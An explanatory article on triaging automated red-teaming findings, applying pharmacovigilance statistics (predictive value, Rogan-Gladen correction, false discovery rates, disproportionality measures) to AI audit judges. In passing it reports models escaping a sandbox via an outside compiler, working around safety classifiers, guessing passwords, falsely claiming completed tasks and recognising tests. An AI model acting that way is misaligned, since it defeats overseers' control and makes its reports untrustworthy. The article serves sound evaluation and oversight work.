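# Triage of automated red-teaming findings when human reviewers are scarce

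## What an automated red-teaming finding is and why review is the bottleneck

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Automated red-teaming uses AI systems to do this to another AI model, searching for inputs or situations in which it behaves badly. People used to do most red-teaming of AI models by hand. A tester thought up a scenario, wrote the fake emails and files it needed, talked to the model and read its replies. AI developers now give much of this work to other models, which can hold thousands of test conversations in the time a person needs for a few. These models write far more reports of bad behaviour than a team of experts can read. Some reports are mistaken, many describe a failure already reported, and one may describe a problem that should delay a release.

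Triage means deciding which of these reports people review, and in what order. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects, often incomplete or wrong, and there have long been too many for experts to review one by one. An AI laboratory can borrow from their field, called pharmacovigilance, as long as it keeps track of where the two situations differ.

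### From a written scenario to a ranked list

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is a convenient pipeline to learn from because anyone can download and run it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it in October 2025. Meridian Labs later took over development and works on it with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. The current version comes with more than 170 ready-made scenarios, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

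Each scenario is a seed instruction, a short prose description of a situation worth trying. One of the ready-made seeds is about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) toward a user in a manic episode. Working from the seed, a model called the investigator ("auditor" in Petri) invents the user, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation begins), and talks to the target, the model under test. If the scenario needs a tool such as an email account or a database, the investigator makes up both the tool and its output. It makes up everything in the conversation except the target's replies. The conversation runs for up to 30 turns by default.

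Two of the investigator's abilities affect how a transcript should be read. When the target refuses, the investigator can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, so one run may contain several attempts, only one of which produced the failure. It can also prefill, which means writing words into the transcript under the target's name and letting the target continue from there. Meridian Labs now leaves prefilling off unless the user asks for it, because many leading models no longer allow it. When it is on, a reader has to check whether the investigator or the target wrote the line that shows the failure.

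When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions. A high score is bad on most of them, such as whether the target did something concretely dangerous or flattered the user unprompted. The judge also writes a justification for each score, citing particular messages. Researchers then sort by score and open the worst transcripts first. They can view the conversation from the target's side or from the investigator's, which includes the investigator's reasoning and tool calls.

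A finding is a machine-generated report that a model failed, together with the transcript the report is based on. Three models contribute to it, and any of them can cause a high score: the target may have misbehaved, the investigator may have built a scenario that made no sense, or the judge may have misread a good answer. How often judges do that is a large, separate question.

Even when an automated judge scores a transcript accurately, a person may still have to work out why the model behaved as it did. In its pilot of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models and saw several of them try to report wrongdoing to outsiders when they came across it in a fictional company's files. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. A judge can correctly score that as whistleblowing, but it took further reading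 and testing to find signs that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than weighing the harm. Anthropic advised tracking the scores and also reading the transcripts carefully, which takes more reviewer time.

### How much there is to read

The best public figures on volume come from Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model released under two levels of safeguards. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. For each model it compared, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigation sessions from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios. Two investigator models each ran every conversation scenario once, and a separate judge scored the results on several dozen dimensions.

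One of those sessions can hold dozens of separate conversations, because the investigator can rewind and restart. In some sessions, the target had real tools on isolated computers, at times with copies of Anthropic's internal code. The judge also scored almost every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance was scored for sexual content and political propaganda too. Assuming a round 40 dimensions, that comes to 164,000 scores for one model, any of which could reveal a real failure or raise a false alarm.

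The whole assessment, of which the audit was one part, generated tens of thousands of targeted transcripts and took many person-days of expert time. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts, somewhere between 0.2% and 5% of the total, depending on the exact counts. Anthropic sampled the transcripts in various ways, rather than simply working down from the highest score, and had models help with the review.

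Anthropic had several models to compare and a release to prepare, and reading the 4,100 audit sessions alone would have taken one person about 1,025 hours, or half a working year. That assumes fifteen minutes a transcript, which seems optimistic for a session with dozens of conversations.

The volume is also growing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, scored on roughly 30 dimensions. By September the number of sessions had risen by more than 75%. A laboratory can double its test runs by buying more computing power, but it takes longer to double the number of people who can tell a worrying transcript from a trivial one.

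The successor models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses their system card, which again has an automated audit as well as a section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a further layer of machine review, in which an investigator with tools for inspecting a model's internal activity goes over the audit transcripts and a judge again scores them from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more on evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Such a score means that the target internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. If the November audit was as large as September's, more than 1,700 transcripts carry that flag, on this dimension alone. The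 flag may be good evidence about the model, but it is too common to help reviewers choose which transcripts to read.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests of a model that works as an office assistant, and the model actually misbehaves in 20 of them. The base rate, the share of test runs that contain a real failure, is 2%.

The judge flags 50 transcripts, of which 15 contain real failures (true positives) and 35 do not (false positives). In one false positive, the model deleted a folder of backups and the judge gave it a 9, but two messages earlier the simulated user had asked it to delete that folder. The positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged findings that are real, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. The judge also missed five real failures, which reviewers can't find by reading the flagged transcripts.

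Of the 15 real findings, 11 show the model claiming to have sent an email when the email tool returned an error. These are duplicates, meaning they report the same underlying failure in different scenes. Three more show the model gushing over a bad business plan, and the last shows it sending the payroll file to an outside address. The 50 flags therefore contain three distinct failures, which differ greatly in severity, or how bad the consequences would be in real use. The laboratory most needs to know about the payroll leak, which appears in only one of the 50 flags.

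If the reviewers only have time for ten transcripts and pick them at random, they can expect about three real findings, roughly two of them about email, and there is a four in five chance that they never open the payroll transcript. This is why triage is needed. The reviewers must still validate whatever they open by establishing that the finding is real, reproducible and caused by the target.

Real base rates vary widely. When Anthropic gave its models a login screen but no password, every production model it tested tried to guess the password in every task, so a reviewer needs to read only a few of those transcripts. By contrast, automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Developers can also choose how readily a detector flags behavior. Anthropic's detector for models that lie about their own work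 is designed to flag only clear-cut cases, which gives reviewers fewer false positives but misses subtler lies.

Judging severity and duplication takes more thought in practice than in the example. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners kept the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test. A reviewer could count this as one failure or two. The partner called the case borderline. Anthropic rated its severity as low, on the grounds that the models had hidden nothing, changed nothing outside the test, used no hacking techniques and had not gone looking for weaknesses. That rating is open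 to argument, but reaching it for this single finding took a search of old records, a comparison between models and several judgements about intent and consequence.

### How drug safety handles its reports

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before it goes on sale, which is too few to reveal a rare reaction. Trial patients also tend to have fewer other illnesses and take fewer other medicines than the people who will eventually use the drug. Pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harmful effects of medicines, therefore relies largely on reports sent in after the drug is on sale. Countries set up their reporting systems in the 1960s, after the thalidomide disaster. The standard account of how to work through these reports is *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), from a Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences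 (CIOMS) working group of regulators and drug companies.

Most of the reports are spontaneous, meaning that a doctor or patient notices something and chooses to report it. A report names the suspected drug, describes the event in terms from a controlled vocabulary so that a computer can count similar events together, and gives basic facts such as the patient's age and sex. It records a suspicion, and someone else has to work out whether the drug caused the event. By 2010 the larger systems were receiving several hundred thousand reports a year, and CIOMS considered manual review of them all "simply no longer practical".

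Assessors work with signals. A signal is information suggesting a possible new causal link that deserves further checking. Assessors can find one by reading case reports. Three cases of a reaction that is very rare in the general population may be enough, and for certain rare and serious events that drugs are known to cause, one case is enough. They can also find one by counting, when a drug and an event appear together in reports more often than the rest of the database would predict, which specialists call disproportionality. CIOMS insisted that counting only helps to find signals and proves nothing about cause. Further work may verify a signal, refute it, or leave it undecided. A refuted signal was probably a false positive, but it stays on file as an observation and can become a signal again if new information arrives.

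In the European Union, *GVP Module IX*, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) guidance on signals, sets a fixed order for the work: detection, then validation and confirmation, then prioritisation, analysis and assessment, and finally a recommendation for action. In EMA's breakdown of the roles, the agency, national authorities and drug companies shared detection and validation, while an expert committee, the PRAC, handled prioritisation and assessment and sent its recommendations to the bodies that make the decisions. The committee therefore spends its time on cases that have already passed a less demanding check.

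The two fields use "validation" differently. Validating a drug signal means checking that the evidence justifies a fuller analysis. Validating a red-teaming finding also requires showing that the target caused the failure, which drug assessors would leave to the assessment stage.

| Drug safety | Automated red-teaming | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model version | A drug stays the same for years, while developers replace models within months |
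| Adverse event | Failure type | Medicine has an agreed vocabulary of events; each laboratory writes its own dimensions |
| Case report | Flagged transcript | A report is somebody's summary; a transcript is the full record |
| Doctor or patient who reports | Investigator and judge | The investigator sets out to provoke the event it reports |
| Signal | Group of findings that points to a new failure | One severe transcript may be enough |

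The last cell in the reporter's row may indicate a problem, because an automated system tends to search for failures in some places more than others. Two other differences help the laboratory.

A laboratory knows how many tests it ran, so if 12 of 4,100 sessions show a failure, it can state a rate and compare it with the last model's. With drug reactions, by contrast, nobody knows how many patients had one and never reported it, and the number who took the drug is often an estimate. Assessors can adjust for estimated use, but their counts still depend on who chose to report. The laboratory's rate doesn't measure how often users encounter the failure, because the sessions come from scenarios that people wrote to find trouble, and the laboratory has no denominator for its users. Anthropic regards its audit scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

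A laboratory can also rerun a test, and can routinely change one element while keeping the rest the same. A drug assessor who suspects that a medicine destroyed a patient's liver can't go back and repeat that patient's treatment without the medicine. To find out what drove the whistleblowing, Anthropic changed one element of the scenario at a time: whether the company's leaders were complicit, how much freedom the model had to act on its own, and how serious the wrongdoing was. Each had a consistent effect, and taking away the model's freedom to act generally lowered the scores most. Reruns use computing time but very little reviewer time, so a laboratory could repeat every flagged scenario twenty times before a person opens the first transcript. What reruns can establish is limited, because they take place in the same invented scene as the original. If the target behaved as it did because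 it recognised a test, it may well recognise the test all twenty times.

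## The arithmetic of false alarms and limited review hours

In the office-assistant example, 15 of the judge's 50 flags were real failures. A laboratory can estimate that share before anyone opens a transcript if it knows the base rate, the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags), and its specificity (the share of harmless runs it leaves unflagged).

If 1% of 4,100 runs, about the size of Anthropic's September audit, contain a real failure, a judge with 90% sensitivity flags about 37 of those 41 failures. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 203 of the 4,059 harmless runs. Reviewers then have 240 flags to check, of which 15% are real, even though the judge classified 95% of all runs correctly. At 99% specificity, the false alarms drop to 41, and 48% of the flags are real.

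The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Odds make it easier to see which number matters most. Before judging, the odds that a run contains a failure are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which makes them 18 to 99, a predictive value of 15%. A judge that caught every failure would raise the multiplier only to 20 and the predictive value to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of harmless runs raises the multiplier to 90. A second judge of the same quality, reading only the flagged transcripts, would multiply the odds by 18 again and bring the predictive value to 77%, but only if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. Two copies of one model will probably misread many of the same transcripts.

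The 1% base rate is too high for ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used an AI grader to label real ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates ranged from about 0.1 to more than 250 per 100,000 replies. At the top of that range, fewer than 5% of the flags from our judge, which has 95% specificity, would be real. For prohibited self-harm content, which the grader found in about 5.5 replies per 100,000, about one flag in a thousand would be real.

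OpenAI's grader must have done much better than that. It flagged self-harm content in only 0.0055% of replies, and its false alarms can't have exceeded that share, so its specificity was above 99.99%. A grader that checks for one narrow problem in mostly innocent conversations can evidently be very specific. An audit judge has a harder job, because it scores dozens of loosely defined dimensions on transcripts that another model designed to look bad. The audit does have the advantage of a higher base rate, because its scenarios provoke failures far more often than ordinary users do.

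### From the flagged rate to the true rate

A laboratory that reports "the judge flagged 5.9% of runs" in our example overstates the failure rate almost sixfold. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. The flagged rate is made up of real failures caught and harmless runs wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

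true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With our numbers, that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in the sensitivity and specificity estimates as well as in the test. In the paper's simulations, intervals built on the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

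The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. The same flagged rate implies that 2.2% of runs fail if the judge's specificity is 96%, but gives a rate slightly below zero if it is 94%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would require people to label about 1,800 harmless transcripts, which would take 450 hours at fifteen minutes each. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated its judge's specificity on one dataset from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. The correction is more reliable for more common behaviours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected the results of a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews made the same criticism. With that judge's 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity, the formula would barely change a raw rate of 20% but would lower a raw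 rate of 5% to 2.1%.

Another way to estimate a failure rate is to skip the judge and spend the same human labels on a random sample of runs. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for its corrected estimate to be more precise than that. If half of all runs fail, about 85% accuracy on both failing and passing runs is enough. If 1% fail, the judge needs more than 99%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although a judge was on an easier benchmark.

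Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. People label a small random sample, the judge labels everything, and the laboratory uses the sample to measure how far the judge is off. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that amounts to this:

estimate = λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled runs) + (human rate − λ × judge's rate, both on labelled runs)

Here λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people label 300 of the 4,100 runs and find three failures, while the judge flags 18 of those 300 and 222 of the other 3,800. With λ at 1, the estimated failure rate is 5.84% + 1% − 6% = 0.84%. The estimator is unbiased for any fixed λ, no matter how biased the judge is.

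The estimate can still be imprecise. In our example, giving the judge full weight more than doubles the standard error compared with ignoring it, because the false alarms add so much noise. The best weight, λ, is about 0.14, which makes the 300 labels as informative as about 340 without the judge. With the 99%-specific judge, they are as informative as about 490. That is a useful saving, but a few dozen labels still won't give a precise estimate of a rare failure.

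The two methods fail under different conditions. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the runs being estimated. Lee and colleagues showed that it becomes biased if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in those runs, as they would be if reviewers had labelled the worst-looking transcripts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, and addresses one case where earlier answers influence what is sampled next. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the base rate to differ, so a laboratory can in principle measure its judge's error rates once and reuse them.

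A laboratory may not be able to reuse a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity for a different target model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on biology questions answered by two models. Each judge was scored by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The correction for judge error divides by this score, so small errors in the score become large errors in the result. In one comparison, using shared figures for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. A laboratory comparing a new release with its predecessor faces the same problem and should label some transcripts from both.

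### Many comparisons at once

False alarms add up across an audit's dimensions. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts on each of 40 dimensions, and its errors were independent, about a third of harmless transcripts would get at least one false flag.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Analysts usually summarise a comparison with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and by convention they call a value below 0.05 significant. If a new model is no different from the last one, comparing them on 40 dimensions will still produce two "significant" changes on average, with an 87% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Comparing the new model with five earlier ones takes 200 tests, with ten false results expected. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling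 and Pigeot, 2012) gives a far larger example from drug safety, where a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions has 225 million pairs to test.

The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%. But for 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that the correction requires about 2.1 times as many test items.

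Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many researchers don't need to guard against every false positive. When a first round of screening produces leads for a second round to check, a few false leads do little damage, but too large a share of them wastes the second round's time. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported results that are false. A red team that sends its findings to human reviewers faces a similar problem.

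Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a cut-off equal to its rank times the chosen rate, divided by the number of tests. The analyst finds the last p-value on the list that is at or below its cut-off, then accepts that result and every one before it. Their example was a trial of two heart attack treatments, with 15 comparisons and a chosen rate of 5%.

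| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0033 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0033 | 0.0300 |
| 10–15 | 0.3240 to 1.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 to 0.0500 |

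Without correction, nine results are significant. Bonferroni keeps three and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. The fourth is the drop in deaths, presumably the result doctors cared about most.

The 5% is an average over many uses of the procedure. The share of false results on any single list may be higher, and no method can prevent this, because if none of the effects is real, a list with one entry is 100% false. Storey (2002) warned of a "false sense of security" because nobody knows how reliable the procedure is in any one case. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) ran 166 tests on language models and kept 77. About four of those could be false, but the procedure doesn't identify which.

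A more basic limitation for red-teaming is that the procedure protects only against false alarms caused by chance, and a judge's errors are often systematic. If a judge wrongly labels a new model's blunter style as hostile, the apparent rise in hostility will have a tiny p-value even after any correction, and more runs will only make it look more certain.

The original proof also assumed independent tests, but an audit scores all its dimensions on the same transcripts. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that works however the tests depend on each other. It replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is like the money a gambler has left after betting one dollar against the claim that nothing is going on. If the claim is true, the gambler ends up with no more than a dollar on average. A laboratory can multiply the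 e-values from successive rounds of tests, so it can keep testing a promising pattern without invalidating the statistics.

A team at Google DeepMind used AI investigators to look for behaviour patterns in other models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without a separate test, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. The researchers then held back half of the queries and used them to test each proposed pattern on fresh outputs. This brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries. A more flexible version, which doesn't need the number of patterns fixed in advance, found more true patterns under the same guarantee.

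I take the 40% to 95% figures seriously as a warning about unaided investigators, though the tasks were mostly harmless curiosities and a finding counted as "true" if the pattern showed up again in 100 new queries. Fresh data matters even more in an audit, because an investigator that rewinds a conversation until something goes wrong has selected its own evidence. Measuring how often the failure occurs requires a new run.

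Madras and colleagues also distinguish patterns from single cases. A false discovery rate suits claims about patterns, such as "this version lies about its tools more often than the last one". The payroll leak is a single event, so if the transcript shows the model sending the file, someone can look into it without a significance test.

Drug safety researchers have tried these methods on their own records. *Early Detection of Pharmacovigilance Signals with Automated Methods* (Ahmed, Thiessard and colleagues, 2012) replayed the French database month by month from 1996 to mid-2002 and checked five automated methods against 243 investigations that the national expert committee had opened. The best method used false discovery rates. With a 5% threshold, it detected 87% of the investigated problems that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the committee began its investigation.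 The study measured agreement with what experts chose to investigate, not whether the suspected problems turned out to be real. The 87% also leaves out problems with three reports or fewer, a group that may well include a red team's worst finding.

Practice still varies. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a drug-safety study, used no formal correction, on the grounds that screening only generates hypotheses, and instead required four statistical methods to agree. All four used the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, on medicines in pregnancy, recommends a "double" false discovery rate, which uses the way adverse events fall into groups, but it treats the expert prioritisation that follows as the most important step. A laboratory could group its dimensions in the same way, with deception in one family and sycophancy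 in another, so that a hundred tests of style don't raise the threshold that a test of sabotage must meet. It should define the families before looking at the results.

### Hours for runs that nobody flagged

So far we have considered only the runs the judge flagged. In our example, the judge also missed four failures among the 3,860 unflagged runs, and the laboratory cannot know this without reading some of those runs.

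Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no failures. If a share r of all unflagged transcripts contained failures, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. More generally, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 ÷ n on the failure rate after n clean results. One per cent of the 3,860 unflagged transcripts is about 39, so after 75 hours of reading, the laboratory still can't rule out that it missed as many failures as the judge caught.

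A sample of 300 can reveal a judge with a serious blind spot. If there were 100 missed failures, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. The chance of including any of the four missed failures here is only about one in four, which may seem a poor return when reading all 240 flags would take only 60 hours.

Blind spots of that size do occur. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, with an automated gate meant to catch bad conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while people who read all of them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The AI judge often detected problems, and in a later batch it noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. No statistical correction could have recovered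 the missed defects from a flagged rate of zero, so somebody had to read conversations that had passed.

People can't read enough replies to find very rare failures, so the laboratory has to rely on machines. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a completely new type of misbehaviour could be without their automated audit finding it. They assumed that the audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, and allowed for up to ten new types at once. This gave a limit of 0.00286%, or about 20 occurrences in the sample. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower, but it assumes that the audit can detect a type from one occurrence. The assumption about what the audit can detect is the weak point of the calculation, and having people read a random sample of replies is one of the few ways to check it.

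A laboratory can spread the work over four releases by reading 75 unflagged transcripts at each and pooling the results, as long as the judge and the scenarios stay much the same. The sample should be random, because the rule of three doesn't apply to transcripts picked for their scores. Reviewers will probably find more failures per hour among transcripts that scored just below the threshold, so reading those is a good use of other review hours.

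### Which finding to open first

Reviewers spend the remaining hours on the flags. Suling and Pigeot describe a triage step in which drug assessors first remove drug-event pairs that are already well documented, very rare or medically implausible, and they warn that this step can also remove real signals. A red team can't safely discard rare findings, because the worst failure it finds may appear only once.

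A reasonable alternative is to open first whatever is likely to avert the most harm per minute of review:

priority = chance that the finding is real × severity × chance that it is new ÷ minutes to review

The formula includes novelty because confirming a known failure again changes nothing. It is an ordinary expected-value calculation and assumes that a confirmed finding leads to a fix. The following example applies it to four findings from the office assistant, using invented but plausible numbers and one hour of reviewer time.

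| Finding | Chance real | Severity | Chance new | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the payroll file to an outside address | 0.3 | 100 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Deleted a folder of backups | 0.2 | 60 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.72 |
| Praised a bad business plan | 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Claimed to have sent an email | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.09 |

The reviewer reads the payroll and backup transcripts, which takes 55 minutes. That leaves too little time for the business plan, so the reviewer spends the last five minutes on the email. If the reviewer had started with the findings most likely to be real, they would not have read the backup transcript.

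The obvious objection is that these scores are made up. Nobody knows that the payroll finding has a 30% chance of being real, or that it is exactly twenty times as bad as flattery, and using two decimal places makes guesses look more reliable than they are.

The top two findings still come first, though only narrowly, if one number in each row is wrong by a factor of two in the direction that hurts them and helps the others. With two such errors per row, they may not. The order within the top pair is unreliable, because raising the chance that the backup finding is real from 0.20 to 0.25 moves it ahead of payroll. That makes no difference when an hour is available, but with 45 minutes, a reviewer who started with the backups would have no time left for payroll. It is therefore worth checking which combination of findings best fits the available time.

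The objection is strongest when applied to the severity scale. Suppose the laboratory uses a 1-to-10 scale and gives the payroll leak 9, the backups 8, the email 4 and the flattery 3. Those ratings look sensible and keep the four findings in the same order of severity as before, but the flattery now has the highest priority and the backups come second. After reading those two, the reviewer has 35 minutes left, and the payroll transcript takes 40. The most serious finding goes unread because the ratings used in the multiplication make the payroll leak count for only three times as much as the flattery.

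I think the formula is worth using for rough sorting. Severity should be scored in widely spaced bands, such as 1, 10 and 100, and near-ties should be treated as ties. Findings in the top band should get at least a short look whatever their score, much as drug assessors will act on a single report of certain rare and serious reactions.

If reviewers record their verdicts, the laboratory can soon use them to estimate the chance that a new finding is real. For example, if 12 of the last 40 flags for data leaks were real, it can start from 30% for the next one and refine that figure with reruns. Review times are even easier to record, but severity is the one input that neither records nor reruns will settle.

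## Disproportionality methods from drug safety and how well they perform

The priority formula ranks one finding at a time. A laboratory also needs to notice when a type of failure has become more prominent in a new model, because that may justify reviewing transcripts that would individually rank too low. Drug regulators look for similar patterns with disproportionality measures, which show whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Regulators can calculate these measures from the reports alone, without knowing how many patients took the drug.

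### Four measures from one table

All the common measures start from the same four counts. In this invented example, a laboratory has 12,000 findings on file, 2,000 about a new model and 10,000 about older ones. The failure type is "false completion", in which a model claims to have finished a task when it has not, as the office assistant did with its emails.

| | False completion | All other findings | Total |
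|---|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 60 | b = 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Older models | c = 150 | d = 9,850 | 10,000 |
| Total | 210 | 11,790 | 12,000 |

The formulas and thresholds below follow Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, except where another source is named. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides one share by another:

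PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1.5% = 2.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds, here 60 to 1,940 for the new model and 150 to 9,850 for the older ones:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = 2.03

The two ratios stay close as long as the failure type makes up a small share of all findings. The standard confidence interval for an odds ratio is:

95% interval = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] = 1.50 to 2.75

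The smallest count contributes most to the square root, so a ratio based on three findings is uncertain by a factor of at least three in each direction, however large the rest of the database is.

The information component (IC) starts from an expected count. If false completion were equally common among the findings about every model, the new model would have the same share of these findings as it has of all findings:

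expected count E = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d) = 2,000 × 210 ÷ 12,000 = 35

The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so 0 means as many findings as expected and 1 means twice as many. The version in *Information component*, from the pvda R documentation, which describes a free statistics package, adds 0.5 to both counts:

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] = log₂(60.5 ÷ 35.5) = 0.77

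Its 95% credibility interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.38 to 1.11.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also compares observed with expected counts. It goes back to DuMouchel (1999), in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, who tried it on reports held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The method assumes that the true ratios of all the drug-reaction pairs in a database follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers. It estimates the shape of the mixture from the whole database, updates it with the counts for one pair, and takes the geometric mean of the result:

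EBGM = exp{Q × [ψ(α₁ + a) − ln(β₁ + E)] + (1 − Q) × [ψ(α₂ + a) − ln(β₂ + E)]}

The α and β values describe the two curves. Q is the probability that this pair belongs to the first curve, given its counts, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a natural logarithm. When a and E are large, the curves have little effect and the formula gives roughly a ÷ E. The curves can't be estimated from the example's single pair, but the answer would normally fall between 1 and the raw ratio of 60 ÷ 35, or 1.71.

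| Measure | Usual threshold | In the example | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-square of at least 4 and 3 or more reports | 2.0, chi-square 21 | Yes, just |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with 3 or more reports | 2.03 (1.50 to 2.75) | Yes |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 0.77 (0.38 to 1.11) | Yes |
| EBGM | Lower limit of the 90% interval (EB05) at least 2 | Below about 1.7 | No |

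Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.05. The 60 findings meet the thresholds for three measures but not for EBGM, mainly because its threshold is set at a larger effect. CIOMS found no gold standard for choosing a threshold. None of these thresholds controls the false discovery rate, so a laboratory that screens many failure types still needs the corrections described earlier.

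Expected counts cause a problem in AI testing that drug assessors rarely face. One drug is usually a tiny part of a national database, but a new model may account for much of a laboratory's findings, and those findings are used to calculate the expected count. The ratio of observed to expected counts therefore cannot exceed the total number of findings divided by the number about the new model. In the example, that limit is 6. If half of all findings were about the new model, the limit would be 2, and even a failure never seen before could not realistically pass the EBGM threshold. The PRR and ROR avoid this problem because they leave the new model out of the comparison group.

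### Shrinking estimates that rest on few reports

DuMouchel worked with tables of millions of cells, most containing a count of 0 or 1. A pair with one report and an expected count of 0.02 has a raw ratio of 50. Chance alone will produce many such pairs, and they would fill the top of any list sorted by raw ratio.

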